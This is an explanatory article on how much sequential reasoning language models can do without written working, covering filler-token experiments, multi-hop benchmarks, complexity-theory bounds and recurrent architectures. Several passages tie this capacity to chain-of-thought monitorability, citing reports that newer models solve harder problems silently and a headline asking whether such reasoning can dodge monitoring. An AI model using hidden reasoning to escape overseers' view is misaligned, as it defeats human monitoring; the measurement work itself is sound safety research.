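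Many recent models also reason in hidden text before they reply, and a tester has to switch that off. Google's Gemini 3 Pro doesn't allow this, so Greenblatt showed it twenty solved examples, which made it reason less often, and counted a reply as wrong if any reasoning came back with it. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because there is a small chance that the service relaying the replies sometimes left the reasoning out.

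*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tests an OpenAI model that people can use with very little reasoning. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before answering.) Astra was instructed not to plan or check anything and to give the final answer as its first token. OpenAI reported zero hidden reasoning tokens for all 71,000 replies in one set of experiments. Rohan Subramani (2026) got the same count in a separate test of Astra. He also notes that Astra still failed the hardest questions some of the time, which would be odd if it were secretly reasoning at length.

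Some of these tests involve more than one pass, because the model makes a pass for each token of its answer. Even then, it can't write down intermediate results.

### Mathematics without working

To test how well models answer without writing steps, Greenblatt collected 907 fairly easy problems from school mathematics competitions. Many need only basic algebra and some arithmetic. Better-known collections were useless for this test because Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to have memorised the answers. It solved 80% to 90% of their problems without writing steps, and did as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones. On the new collection, its success rate fell steadily as the problems got harder.

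When models had to answer immediately, GPT-3.5 solved 11% of these problems, GPT-4 17%, Claude Opus 4 37%, Opus 4.5 45% and Gemini 3 Pro 47%. OpenAI's models improved slowly for a long time, reaching only 21% with GPT-5.1 and 27% with GPT-5.2. GPT-6 Astra then scored 77% on 897 problems that appear to come from the same collection, but with different prompts.

Researchers often convert such scores into a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to solve the problems that a model gets right half of the time. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025) used Opus 4.5's estimates of how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, a selective American high-school competition, instead of timing people. By these estimates, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that take three to four minutes when the prompt contained each problem five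 times.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) presents results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models. The institute found a large jump in 2026 in the length of problems that models can solve without written working. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings from 凤凰网. For the models the institute had tested earlier, the figure was at most about six minutes. Both times are estimates. Subramani writes that this time horizon had previously been doubling about once a year.

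Astra's horizon is hard to estimate. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers 37 benchmarks, 31 of them with single-token answers, and Astra scored at least 98% on ten. Scores that high leave the fitted curve almost flat, and the curve for the single-token benchmarks gives a horizon of 2.5 hours. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks that Astra is assumed to fail, with problems of 2 to 96 hours, lowers the estimate to 19 minutes. Removing the benchmarks that Astra had nearly solved gives nine minutes. The post gives a likely range of 15 to 40 minutes. At an 80% success rate instead of 50%, the estimate with the imaginary benchmarks is about a minute and a half.

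The horizon also varies widely with the task. Among the 16 benchmarks that allow a usable estimate, it ranges from 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle whose entries constrain one another, to 2.6 hours for judging from an AI agent's actions whether it is committing sabotage. The median is two to three minutes. Astra solved 78% of 900 chess puzzles, which have a horizon of about a minute, and 31% of the Sudoku puzzles.

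### Chains of facts

A question such as "Which element's atomic number is the number of squares on a chessboard?" takes two dependent steps, often called hops. The model has to recall that a chessboard has 64 squares before it can identify element 64. Such questions test depth more directly than competition problems because it is fairly clear which steps depend on which.

A model can answer a question that requires combining two facts without working out the step in between if the question's starting point and answer often appear together in the training text. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, excluded questions where the two might have appeared together in training. The best models combined the facts they knew about 80% of the time when the middle step was a country, but only about 5% of the time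 when it was a year.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, built questions from largely unrelated facts and designed them so that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly. Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% and 34%. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

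One comparison from the same work separates width from depth. Some questions required adding two recalled numbers, such as a person's age at death and the atomic number of an element. A model can recall both at the same time and then add them. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of these questions right and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. Other questions required naming the element whose atomic number equals such a sum. This takes just one more fact, but the model can't start looking for it until it has the sum. Opus 4.5's score fell to 7.3% and Gemini 3 Pro's to 36.0%.

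Models that answer without writing steps down are also limited in how much they can do in parallel. They did better at adding the answers to several separate questions than at following a chain with the same number of hops, but the advantage was smaller than Greenblatt had expected. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) found a similar limit with a simpler task. The prompt listed words with a number for each, and the model had to look up a few words at a time and add their numbers to a running total. Without written reasoning, even very large models could handle only a few additions per reply. Constant-depth threshold circuits can add any quantity of numbers, so this failure reflects what the models had learned more than the limits of their architecture.

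Recalling facts seems to be harder for these models than following links between them. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the prompt, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Any layer can read a table in the prompt, but a fact learned in training is stored in the weights of particular layers and is unavailable if the chain reaches it after those layers have run. Tables in the prompt can also be merged in pairs, like chess moves, so a chain of ten look-ups needs only four rounds of merging. Astra made no errors in a look-up task with chains of up to ten hops.

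Subramani wrote 24 new questions and put each one to Astra and to an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at least 20 times. In four of them, the model has to identify a national capital, identify the inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and give the element with that atomic number. The four questions describe the same capital in increasingly indirect ways.

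| How the question identifies the capital | Dependent steps | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| As the last capital downstream on the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| By the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| By the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

The difference between 70% and 62% is too small to mean anything with 50 attempts each, but the overall decline is clear. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are obscure, and Sol's at two or three. Subramani estimates that people who know the facts would need less than two minutes to answer the questions Astra gets wrong. Yet Astra can solve competition problems that take people far longer.

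### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Filler tokens are irrelevant text, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, placed between a question and its answer. The network processes them in the same pass as the question, so, like a longer list of moves, they add width but no depth. Each token adds a position where the network can attend to the question, then compute and store a partial result that the answer's position can use in a higher layer.

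In a 2025 paper on padding, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers, an idealised form of attention and a polynomial number of filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in a uniform version of TC0. Earlier proofs had shown only that they could solve no problems outside that class. That much filler therefore can't enable a fixed-depth transformer to track five balls through sequences of every length, unless TC0 = NC1, but it can help with problems that split into many independent parts.

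Researchers at first found that filler tokens did not help ordinary language models. In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (2023), Sachan reports that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did not improve. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small transformers to use a row of dots as filler. One task was to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Filler suits this task because a network can check different triples at different positions. The networks learned to use the dots only after carefully designed training. Pfau and colleagues warned that larger models might behave differently from the commercial ones of the time.

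Greenblatt found that more recent models do gain, without special training. The table shows the change in percentage points on the 907 competition problems.

| Model | Problem given five times | Counting to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | +4.0 | +2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | +5.3 | +7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +6.0 | +5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +6.6 | +7.2 |

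Claude Opus 3 was the first model to gain measurably from repeated problems, rising from 19.2% to 21.9%. The changes for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 are small enough to be chance. Greenblatt estimates that repeating a problem lets a capable model solve problems about 1.3 times as long. Dots and meaningless Latin worked about as well as counting when used as filler.

A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested that the prompt might just be telling the model to try harder. Greenblatt tested this by promising Opus 4.5 filler and not providing any. It scored 45.8%, almost the same as the 45.2% with an ordinary prompt. With real filler it scored about 51%, even when the prompt called the numbers "distractor tokens" or didn't mention them, so the improvement came from the extra positions.

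Repeating the question also lets every position in the second copy attend to the whole question, even though a decoder can't look ahead. If the prompt for Chen and colleagues' chain of look-ups appeared twice, positions in the second copy of the tables could attend to the codes in the first, and the model could merge the tables in pairs.

Adding more filler doesn't always improve accuracy. On random arithmetic problems, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 46.8% to 58.7% when the filler counted to 100, but only to 55.5% when it counted to 1,000. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with filler, though some of that drop may come from the rule that counted any reply with reasoning as wrong. Repeating the problems raised its accuracy to 68.3%.

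Astra gained more than the earlier models. Counting to 500 raised its score on competition mathematics by 12.4 points from 77.1%. But counting to ten lowered its score on a strategy task with numerical answers by 14.2 points.

The gains on chains of facts look surprising, since each step in those questions depends on the one before. Filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Greenblatt notes that filler can help with very serial problems even though it can't remove the limit set by the number of layers. A model may be using its layers inefficiently, for example by multiplying digit by digit when a more parallel method would need fewer sequential steps. The extra positions give it room to use the more parallel method. They may also give it several attempts at recalling a fact, so that it more often has the fact in time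 for the next step.

### Why the scores have risen

There are several possible reasons for the improvement, and they predict different patterns.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| More layers, or layers that run more than once | Scores rise with depth, most of all on long chains |
| Better use of the same layers | Scores rise without any change in architecture |
| Memorised partial results | Scores are high on familiar facts and low on new ones |
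| Problems that were never deep | The longest chain matters more than the time a person needs |

OpenAI hasn't published Astra's number of layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as saying that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. How much a factor of two matters depends on the problem. If each step of a chain takes a fixed number of layers, twice the layers allow about twice the steps, which is too few to take a model from GPT-4's poor results on two hops to Astra's four or five. But if the updates can be merged in a tree, twice the layers roughly square the length of the chain. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, 33 layers are enough for 128 updates and 65 for 32,768.

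Fortune (2026) reports that Astra also uses recurrent depth, a design that runs some layers more than once. Subramani suggests that this helps with chains of facts by giving the model a second chance to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. A hop that comes too late in the first run can then succeed in the second, with only a modest increase in total depth. Raschka considers the design a minor change, and notes that the developers of Nanbeige 4.2, an open model that uses it, found two runs to be the best compromise and saw hardly any gain from more.

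Architecture can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without written steps when basic training has made them better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes also help. The first finding supports the idea that models learn to use their layers better. Subramani objects that calling a model more intelligent doesn't explain how it fits more dependent steps into a pass. The filler results partly answer this objection by showing that recent models can use extra positions that didn't help GPT-4.

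Memorisation clearly plays some part. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni et al., 2024) found that models taught invented facts couldn't combine two of them in one pass, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. When Greenblatt chose better-known facts for two-hop questions, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. But memorised answers can't explain Astra's lead over Sol, because Subramani had only just written the questions.

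Memorised partial results are harder to rule out, and they shorten a chain for real. One of Greenblatt's randomly generated arithmetic problems was

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)),

where // means dividing and rounding down. There are far too many such expressions to memorise. But with whole numbers from −99 to 99, there are only 39,601 possible first multiplications, and a model could store every product. Multiplying −35 by 23 then takes one look-up instead of several steps with digits and carries.

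The expression has six operations and a depth of five, since only the subtraction on the left can be done in parallel with the others. A person would need a minute or two with pencil and paper, mostly for the multiplications. Competition problems can take a person much longer without having a much longer chain of dependent steps, because the person tries several approaches one after another and works out every sum digit by digit. A network can try the approaches at the same time and look up many of the sums. This would explain how Astra can solve half-hour mathematics problems and still fail at two-minute questions about rivers and airports. Its low scores on KenKen and Sudoku fit this explanation too, since each entry in those puzzles may depend on others. Subramani's questions are better evidence because the order of their steps is known.

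## How written steps add depth

A model that writes before it answers can use more sequential steps than one pass allows. The top layer's result determines the next token, which enters the bottom layer in the next pass. That pass can then build on the earlier result using all of its layers. If a 32-layer network writes *k* tokens before a one-token answer, the longest chain of dependent layers grows from 32 to 32 × (*k* + 1). In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe this as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero.

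Unwritten results don't get this reset, because later tokens can use them only in layers above the one that produced them. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) likewise describes written thinking as a way to turn a deep internal representation into tokens that the model can read as input. But a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries only about 17 bits, while an internal vector can hold tens of thousands of bits. Some architectures avoid this limit by feeding the vector itself back into the model.

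### Writing out a chess game

Suppose a model has read the nine-ply opening and now writes down which piece made each move, with capitals for White:

> P p P p P n B p B

To write the last letter, the model must identify the piece that stood on d3. It finds the latest earlier ply that ended on d3, which is the seventh, and copies the seventh letter. If no earlier ply ended on the square, it takes the letter from the starting position, as with the knight from g8. Each letter takes only a few look-ups, however long the game is and however often the piece has moved. Castling needs an exception because the rook moves without a ply of its own.

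The model could also write more after each ply. The table assumes one token per square name or piece, a speed of 100 tokens a second, and moves that change only two squares.

| What the model writes after each ply | Tokens per ply | Tokens and passes for 80 plies | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The piece that moved | 1 | 80 | 0.8 seconds |
| The two changed squares and their contents | 4 | 320 | 3.2 seconds |
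| All 64 squares | 64 | 5,120 | 51 seconds |

Even the shortest version gives a 32-layer network a chain of 81 × 32, or 2,592, layers, including the pass for the answer. Writing the whole board after every ply takes 64 times as many passes, but most of the extra depth is wasted because the squares of one board don't depend on one another. It does keep the current position in the last 64 tokens, which makes the position easier to judge. A shorter compromise is to write one letter per ply and the full board once at the end, which takes 144 tokens.

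### What a given number of steps can do

Li, Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer of constant depth can reproduce any circuit with *T* gates by writing about *T* tokens, as long as *T* grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length *n*. Each token is the output of one gate. The position vector for each step contains the next gate's type and the positions of its two inputs. Attention retrieves the input bits, and the feed-forward network combines them. The circuit can have any depth, because the transformer computes each gate in a new pass through its layers. The network needs only a constant number of bits for each number it stores, and vectors whose length grows as log *n*. However, its position vectors contain the circuit's wiring, so each input length needs its own network.

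*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes a transformer that uses the same weights for every length. It simulates a Turing machine, the simple tape-reading computer of complexity theory, and writes one token for each step of the machine. Each token records only the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the direction it moved. To read a tape cell, the transformer adds up the earlier movements to find the machine's current position, then finds the latest step that wrote there. The chess model likewise finds the latest ply that ended on d3.

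That look-up has to match places exactly, which is awkward because attention produces averages. At position *i*, a count *x* appears as *x*/*i*, so the same count looks different at different positions. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by rescaling the vector

(*x*/*i*, 1/*i*, −*x*/*i*, −1/*i*)

to length one. The *i* cancels, and the dot product of two such vectors is 1 exactly when their counts are equal. The construction needs layers that can normalise a chosen part of a vector, which slightly generalises the standard design. It also assumes that attention divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions, that each position attends only to earlier ones, and that precision grows as the logarithm of the total number of tokens.

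| Written steps for an input of length *n* | For *n* = 80 | What a transformer of fixed depth can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log *n* | 7 | Only problems in L |
| About *n* | 80 | Every system with a fixed number of states, including chess on an ordinary board, and everything a Turing machine can do in linear time |
| Any polynomial, such as *n*² | 6,400 | Exactly the problems in P |

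The last row includes Rule 110 and the circuit value problem, which no fixed number of layers can solve in one pass unless TC0 = P. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. Li, Liu and colleagues explain why such short chains add so little. A chain of seven binary tokens has only 128 possible texts. A circuit can test all of them at once, checking in parallel whether the model would have written each token after the ones before it, and take the answer from the one text that passes. With fixed-point arithmetic, this method keeps a chain of about log *n* tokens inside TC0. For a chain of 80 binary tokens, the circuit would have to test about 10²⁴ texts.

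In November, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that however many steps a model takes, enough additional steps would let it solve more problems. For any reasonable step count *r*(*n*) of at least *n*, and any ε above zero, a model can solve problems in *r*(*n*)^(1+ε) steps that it can't solve in *r*(*n*). With a million input tokens and ε = 0.1, that is roughly four million steps instead of one million if *r*(*n*) = *n*, ignoring constant factors. Merrill and Sabharwal's simulations establish a gap only between *t* and *t*⁹ steps. Le and colleagues narrow this gap by padding the inputs with blank symbols. If *n*^1.1 steps were no better than *n*, padding would imply that *n*^1.2 steps were no better than *n*^1.1, and repeating the argument would eventually contradict the result from the simulations.

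The theorem doesn't depend on any conjecture, because it rests on the proved fact that a Turing machine can solve more problems when it has more time. But each written step adds work as well as depth, so the theorem doesn't show that depth alone explains the gain.

### Shallow networks with and without steps

To isolate the effect of depth, Li, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers in three ways, each on up to 64 million examples. Some networks learned only from final answers. Others learned to write hand-designed intermediate results first. A third set learned to output the same intermediate results at earlier positions but didn't receive them back as input, so it had the extra information without the extra depth.

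For permutations of five objects, the intermediate results were the running products. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five objects. For repeated squaring, the network started from a number below 1,000 and squared it again and again modulo a prime below 1,000. With written steps, a one-layer network did this perfectly. For circuit value, the network wrote four tokens per gate: its type, its two input values and its output. On all three tasks, the networks that wrote steps did better than both other sets, and the gap was largest for shallow networks. On addition modulo 7, which needs little depth, shallow networks in the third set also did well at moderate lengths.

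The failures without written steps aren't all due to a lack of depth. Tracking permutations of five objects needs only logarithmic depth, and Merrill and Sabharwal's later networks learned to do it over long lists without written steps. Repeated squaring is an even weaker test of depth, because the modulus is a known prime, which allows the kind of shortcut that the maker of a time-lock puzzle uses. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their version doesn't meet the conditions under which cryptographers consider repeated squaring hard. Written steps seem to make these tasks both possible to express and easier to learn.

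### How many steps are necessary

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that some tasks need long chains of thought. They study transformers with a fixed number of layers and heads, in which each attention head reads only the highest-scoring position.

The proof starts by fixing some of the input bits, as in the proof that AC0 circuits can't compute parity, so that each internal vector depends on only a few of the remaining bits. Fixing a few more bits for each written token then determines the whole chain, and with it the answer. If the chain is much shorter than the input, most bits are still free at that point. But parity can't be determined while any bit is free, because changing that bit changes the answer. The number of written steps must therefore grow at least in proportion to the number of bits.

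| Task | Steps that are necessary, up to a constant | Steps that are enough, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of *N* bits | *N* | *N* |
| Product of two *N*-digit binary numbers | *N* | *N* log *N* |
| Median of *N* numbers | *N* | *N* |
| Whether a route exists in a one-way network with *E* links and *V* points | *E* log *V* | *E* log *V* |

The linear lower bound for multiplication holds even for a single digit in the middle of the product. The school method takes about *N*² steps, so a better algorithm can shorten the chain considerably, even though it still needs at least a linear number of steps.

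Amiri and colleagues show that a system with a fixed number of states needs either no written steps or a number proportional to the length of the list. Those that need none are the ones AC0 circuits can track. Five balls and idealised chess aren't among them, so for this type of transformer the worst games take a number of written steps proportional to the number of plies. The result doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture, but it does depend on the restricted form of attention. Transformers with ordinary attention can count flips, so they don't need written steps for parity. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether such models could learn to solve these tasks with much shorter chains.

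The experiments used ordinary training and suggest that the number of written steps can be reduced only modestly at best. On lists of up to 500 bits, networks could compute parity when they wrote down roughly every third running result, but failed when they wrote down fewer. To find the median, the networks listed the smaller half of the numbers in order, and leaving out every second one caused some failures. Filler tokens helped with parity far less than real intermediate results did.

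### Learning to write useful steps

These theorems show that suitable steps exist, and Li, Liu and colleagues supplied them by hand. Developers of reasoning models often use reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer and leave the model to find the steps. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) reports that this training gradually lengthened a model's chains of thought on a path-finding task.

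Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, analyse when rewarding only the final answer teaches a model to reason in steps. Their task gives a model the links of two separate chains, in any order, and a starting point, and asks for the end of that point's chain. The model may write as many points as it likes and earns a reward if it stops at the correct end. Although it could move back and forth along the chain for a long time and still earn the full reward, training leads it to follow the links one by one, provided that enough examples start near the end. Training time grows only polynomially with the chain's length, and the learned method works from any starting point.

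Without such easy examples, the model hardly changes even after exponentially long training. An untrained model sometimes jumps to a distant point or to the other chain. If it starts far from the end, it almost certainly makes such a jump along the way and is then equally likely to finish at either end. Improving a single step therefore barely affects the reward, so training gets almost no signal. If it starts near the end, improving a step noticeably raises its chance of success.

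The proof covers one-layer networks with simplified attention that already have a slight preference for moving forward. Ran-Milo and colleagues also tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general language model, using systems of equations whose variables depend on one another. After training only on problems of the highest complexity, level 15, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. Training on a mixture of levels 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2%, and training only on levels 1 to 10 still gave 91.6% on level 15. Training only on very simple problems also failed. For problems with a single chain of dependencies, another language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as ones where Qwen traced the chain back and then computed the values in order.

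### Delay and errors

Written steps make the user wait. More processors can speed up the arithmetic inside a pass, but the next pass can't start until the previous token exists. Liu and colleagues therefore argue for hardware that performs each step faster. Their example is Cerebras's processors, which are the size of a silicon wafer and have very fast on-chip memory.

Each token attends to everything before it, so later tokens in a long chain also take more computation. For an 80-ply game, each attention head makes about 9,600 comparisons between tokens if the model writes one letter per ply, and about 13.5 million if it writes the full board every time.

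Errors can also accumulate. If each of 80 steps is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain is right 45% of the time, or 92% if each step is right 99.9% of the time. In practice, the error rate per step may rise as the chain grows. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates that attention spreads over more positions with every step, so the model retrieves the current state less reliably. The paper's limit on how much state a model can track depends on modelling assumptions, but a rising error rate would make long chains fail sooner than calculated above.

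Writing the full board after each ply creates 5,120 opportunities for error, compared with 80 when writing one letter per ply, though most of the 5,120 tokens only copy a square that hasn't changed. With one letter per ply, a wrong letter carries over to that piece's later moves but doesn't affect the record of the other pieces. A model can also check its work and correct mistakes, but checking takes more steps.

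### Many short answers or one long chain

Sampling many short answers in parallel and taking the most common one is faster than writing one long chain, but it doesn't help much on a problem that is too deep for each short answer. A majority vote is a single threshold gate, so a thousand constant-depth circuits followed by a vote still have constant depth.

Mirtaheri and colleagues prove a theorem about a graph with two disconnected parts, where a model must say which of two destinations can be reached from a starting point. If TC0 doesn't contain all of L, a vote over polynomially many chains of thought of constant length does hardly better than random guessing, while one chain of polynomial length can solve every case.

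A second result covers longer chains and assumes, for simplicity, that a model explores the network one point at a time. In the example, the route passes a series of junctions, each with a short and a long road to the next, and the two roads look the same at the start. A chain with just enough steps for the shortest route has to guess the short road at every junction. With ten junctions, about one chain in a thousand does so, and the rest have to guess the destination. A checker that recognises a complete route would need roughly a thousand chains to find one. A majority vote would need on the order of a million, because the few informed votes have to stand out from the random ones. A single chain with about twice as many steps can reach the destination even when it guesses wrong, because it has enough steps to take the long roads.

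In experiments on tasks with many dependent steps, written reasoning helped more than parallel sampling. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested Google's Gemma 3 on a running-total task, giving it as many tokens for parallel samples as it used for written reasoning. Voting among the samples improved accuracy only slightly, far less than written reasoning did. Liu and colleagues cite similar results on competition mathematics, where longer chains of reasoning did better than majority voting with the same number of tokens.

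*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tests what to do after a model's first long chain of reasoning. On competition mathematics and programming, generating independent answers and choosing among them by vote or with tests did better than asking a model to answer again and again with its earlier answers in view. This seems to contradict the benefit of written steps, but each sample was already a full chain of reasoning. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text didn't lower accuracy, so the longer input wasn't the main problem. Models that saw their earlier answers reasoned less and tended to repeat them, including the mistakes.

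The best use of extra tokens therefore depends on why the answers are wrong. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models this by comparing the error floors of voting and longer thinking. As the number of samples grows, the error rate of a vote approaches the share of questions on which each sample is more likely to be wrong than right. Longer thinking has its own floor, and the method with the lower floor does better. In the paper's example, voting did better when the correlation between the samples' failures was 0 or 0.2, and longer thinking did better at 0.5 or 0.8. If every sample stops before a necessary step, their failures are strongly correlated. Once each chain is long enough, the remaining errors are more often independent slips, which a vote can correct. The samples can also run at the same time, so the delay is only that of the longest one (*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without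 Thinking*, 2025).

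## Architectures that carry a state forward

Written steps carry information from one pass to the next. A recurrent network carries it from one token to the next inside a single pass, in a running vector *h*. A classical recurrent layer updates this vector with a rule such as

*h*ᵢ = tanh(*W* *h*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ),

where *x*ᵢ represents the new token, *W* is a grid of learned weights, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. One such layer, with a simple threshold in place of tanh, can track any system with finitely many states, a classical result that Merrill and colleagues use in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*. It can keep one number for each pair of a state and an update, and turn on the number for the pair that has just occurred. For five balls that makes 120 × 120, or 14,400 numbers, however long the list is.

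The drawback is slow training, because each token's state depends on the previous token's state. A transformer with 96 layers can train on a text of 32,768 tokens in 96 steps, because each layer processes all the tokens at once. Liu and colleagues count 96 steps per token for a recurrent network of the same size, or about 3.1 million steps. That count is right only if the top layer's result feeds back into the bottom layer at the next token. In an ordinary stack, the second layer can process the first token while the first layer processes the second, so the longest chain of dependent steps is 32,768 + 95, still more than 300 times as long as the transformer's.

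### Linear updates

Removing the tanh gives the linear update of a state-space model:

*h*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ *h*ᵢ₋₁ + *b*ᵢ,

where *A*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ depend only on the current token. Like functions of the form *ax* + *b*, two such updates merge into one, with the matrix *A*₂*A*₁ and the vector *A*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂, so a tree can combine a whole text in logarithmic depth.

The amount of computation in a merge depends on the matrices. If *h* holds 100 numbers, a full matrix has 10,000 entries, and multiplying two of them in the usual way takes a million multiplications. A diagonal matrix has at most 100 nonzero entries, so a merge takes 100 multiplications. Mamba uses diagonal matrices, which can't swap two entries of *h*. One layer with unrestricted matrices can track any finite system, but training it at scale takes too much computation. For more recent designs, researchers have looked for matrices that need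 little memory and computation but can still move information between entries.

### A swap as a reflection

Swapping two entries of the running vector, say 3 and 7, turns (3, 7) into (7, 3). On a graph, this is a reflection in the diagonal line where both coordinates are equal. Points on the line, such as (5, 5), stay where they are, and the direction at right angles to it, (1, −1), is reversed. When a matrix only rescales a direction, the scaling factor is called an eigenvalue. A swap therefore has the eigenvalues 1 and −1.

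DeltaNet, a recurrent architecture from 2021, uses matrices of the form

*A* = *I* − *β* *k* *k*ᵀ,

where *I* is the matrix that changes nothing, *k* is a vector of length 1 and *β* is a number. The layer computes *k* and *β* from the current token. The matrix multiplies the direction *k* by 1 − *β* and leaves every direction at right angles to it alone. For a vector of 100 entries, storing it takes only 101 numbers. If *k* points in the direction (1, −1), *β* has the following effect:

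| *β* | Eigenvalue in the direction *k* | (3, 7) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (3, 7) |
| 1 | 0 | (5, 5) |
| 2 | −1 | (7, 3) |

The original DeltaNet keeps *β* between 0 and 1, so it can average the two entries, which erases the difference between them, but it can't swap them. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues double *β* in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024). This adds no computation, and the matrix still never lengthens a vector, so repeated updates remain stable.

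Mamba can't track a light switch over sequences of every length, and Grazzi and colleagues prove that DeltaNet can't either without this change. Suppose the layer keeps a single number *h*, and each flip turns *h* into *ah* + *b*. If *a* is zero or positive, repeated flips either bring *h* closer to one value or push it further in one direction. If *h* is stored with a fixed number of digits, it eventually has the same value after an odd number of flips as after an even number. With *a* = −1 and *b* = 1, *h* can alternate between 0 and 1 forever. The theorem extends this argument to matrices and to any fixed number of layers, and it doesn't depend on a conjecture.

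In the experiments, the networks were trained to compute the parity of lists of up to 40 bits, then tested on lists of up to 256. Mamba and DeltaNet did about as well as guessing with the original eigenvalue range, but the best run of each was perfect with the wider range. Another test used five objects and only swaps, with 32 updates in each training list. One layer of DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned the task fully, while five layers without them got only slightly past the training length. Mamba did poorly with or without negative eigenvalues, as expected from its diagonal matrices.

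Arbitrary permutations of five objects were much harder, and no network got whole lists of 30 permutations right. Such a permutation can take four swaps, but DeltaNet makes only one reflection per token, which is enough for one swap. When Grazzi and colleagues spread each permutation over four tokens, a five-layer network could follow about 50 permutations.

### Several reflections, or a rotation, for each token

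*DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the layer several reflections per token instead of lengthening the input. A reflection can swap two objects, and a permutation that moves *m* objects takes at most *m* − 1 swaps, so four reflections are enough for any permutation of five objects. The work grows in proportion to the number of reflections, but the depth hardly grows, because a list four times as long needs only two more rounds of pairwise merging.

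They trained single-layer networks on lists of up to 128 permutations and tested them on lists of up to 512. Three balls needed two reflections per token, and all permutations of five balls needed four, as the formula predicts. But two reflections were also enough for four balls, where the formula gives three, and for A5, where it gives four.

The saving comes from geometry. The permutations of four balls combine in the same way as the rotations of a cube, and those in A5 in the same way as the rotations of a dodecahedron. Any rotation in three dimensions can be made from two reflections, so a layer with two reflections can track A5 by rotating a point in three-dimensional space. Siems and colleagues found signs of this in a network trained on permutations of four balls. One of its heads had both values of *β* close to 2, and three dimensions accounted for more than 95% of the variation in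 its *k* vectors. Adding layers worked less well than adding reflections, and even five layers with one reflection each failed to learn the permutations of four balls.

A plain chess move takes two of these matrices. Suppose the running state has a row for each square, and a piece moves from d3 to c4. A matrix with *β* = 1 first erases the row for c4, and a matrix with *β* = 2 then swaps the rows for d3 and c4, which leaves d3 empty. One matrix can't do both, because *I* − *β* *k* *k*ᵀ is symmetric, so it must copy the same share of c4 to d3 as it copies of d3 to c4.

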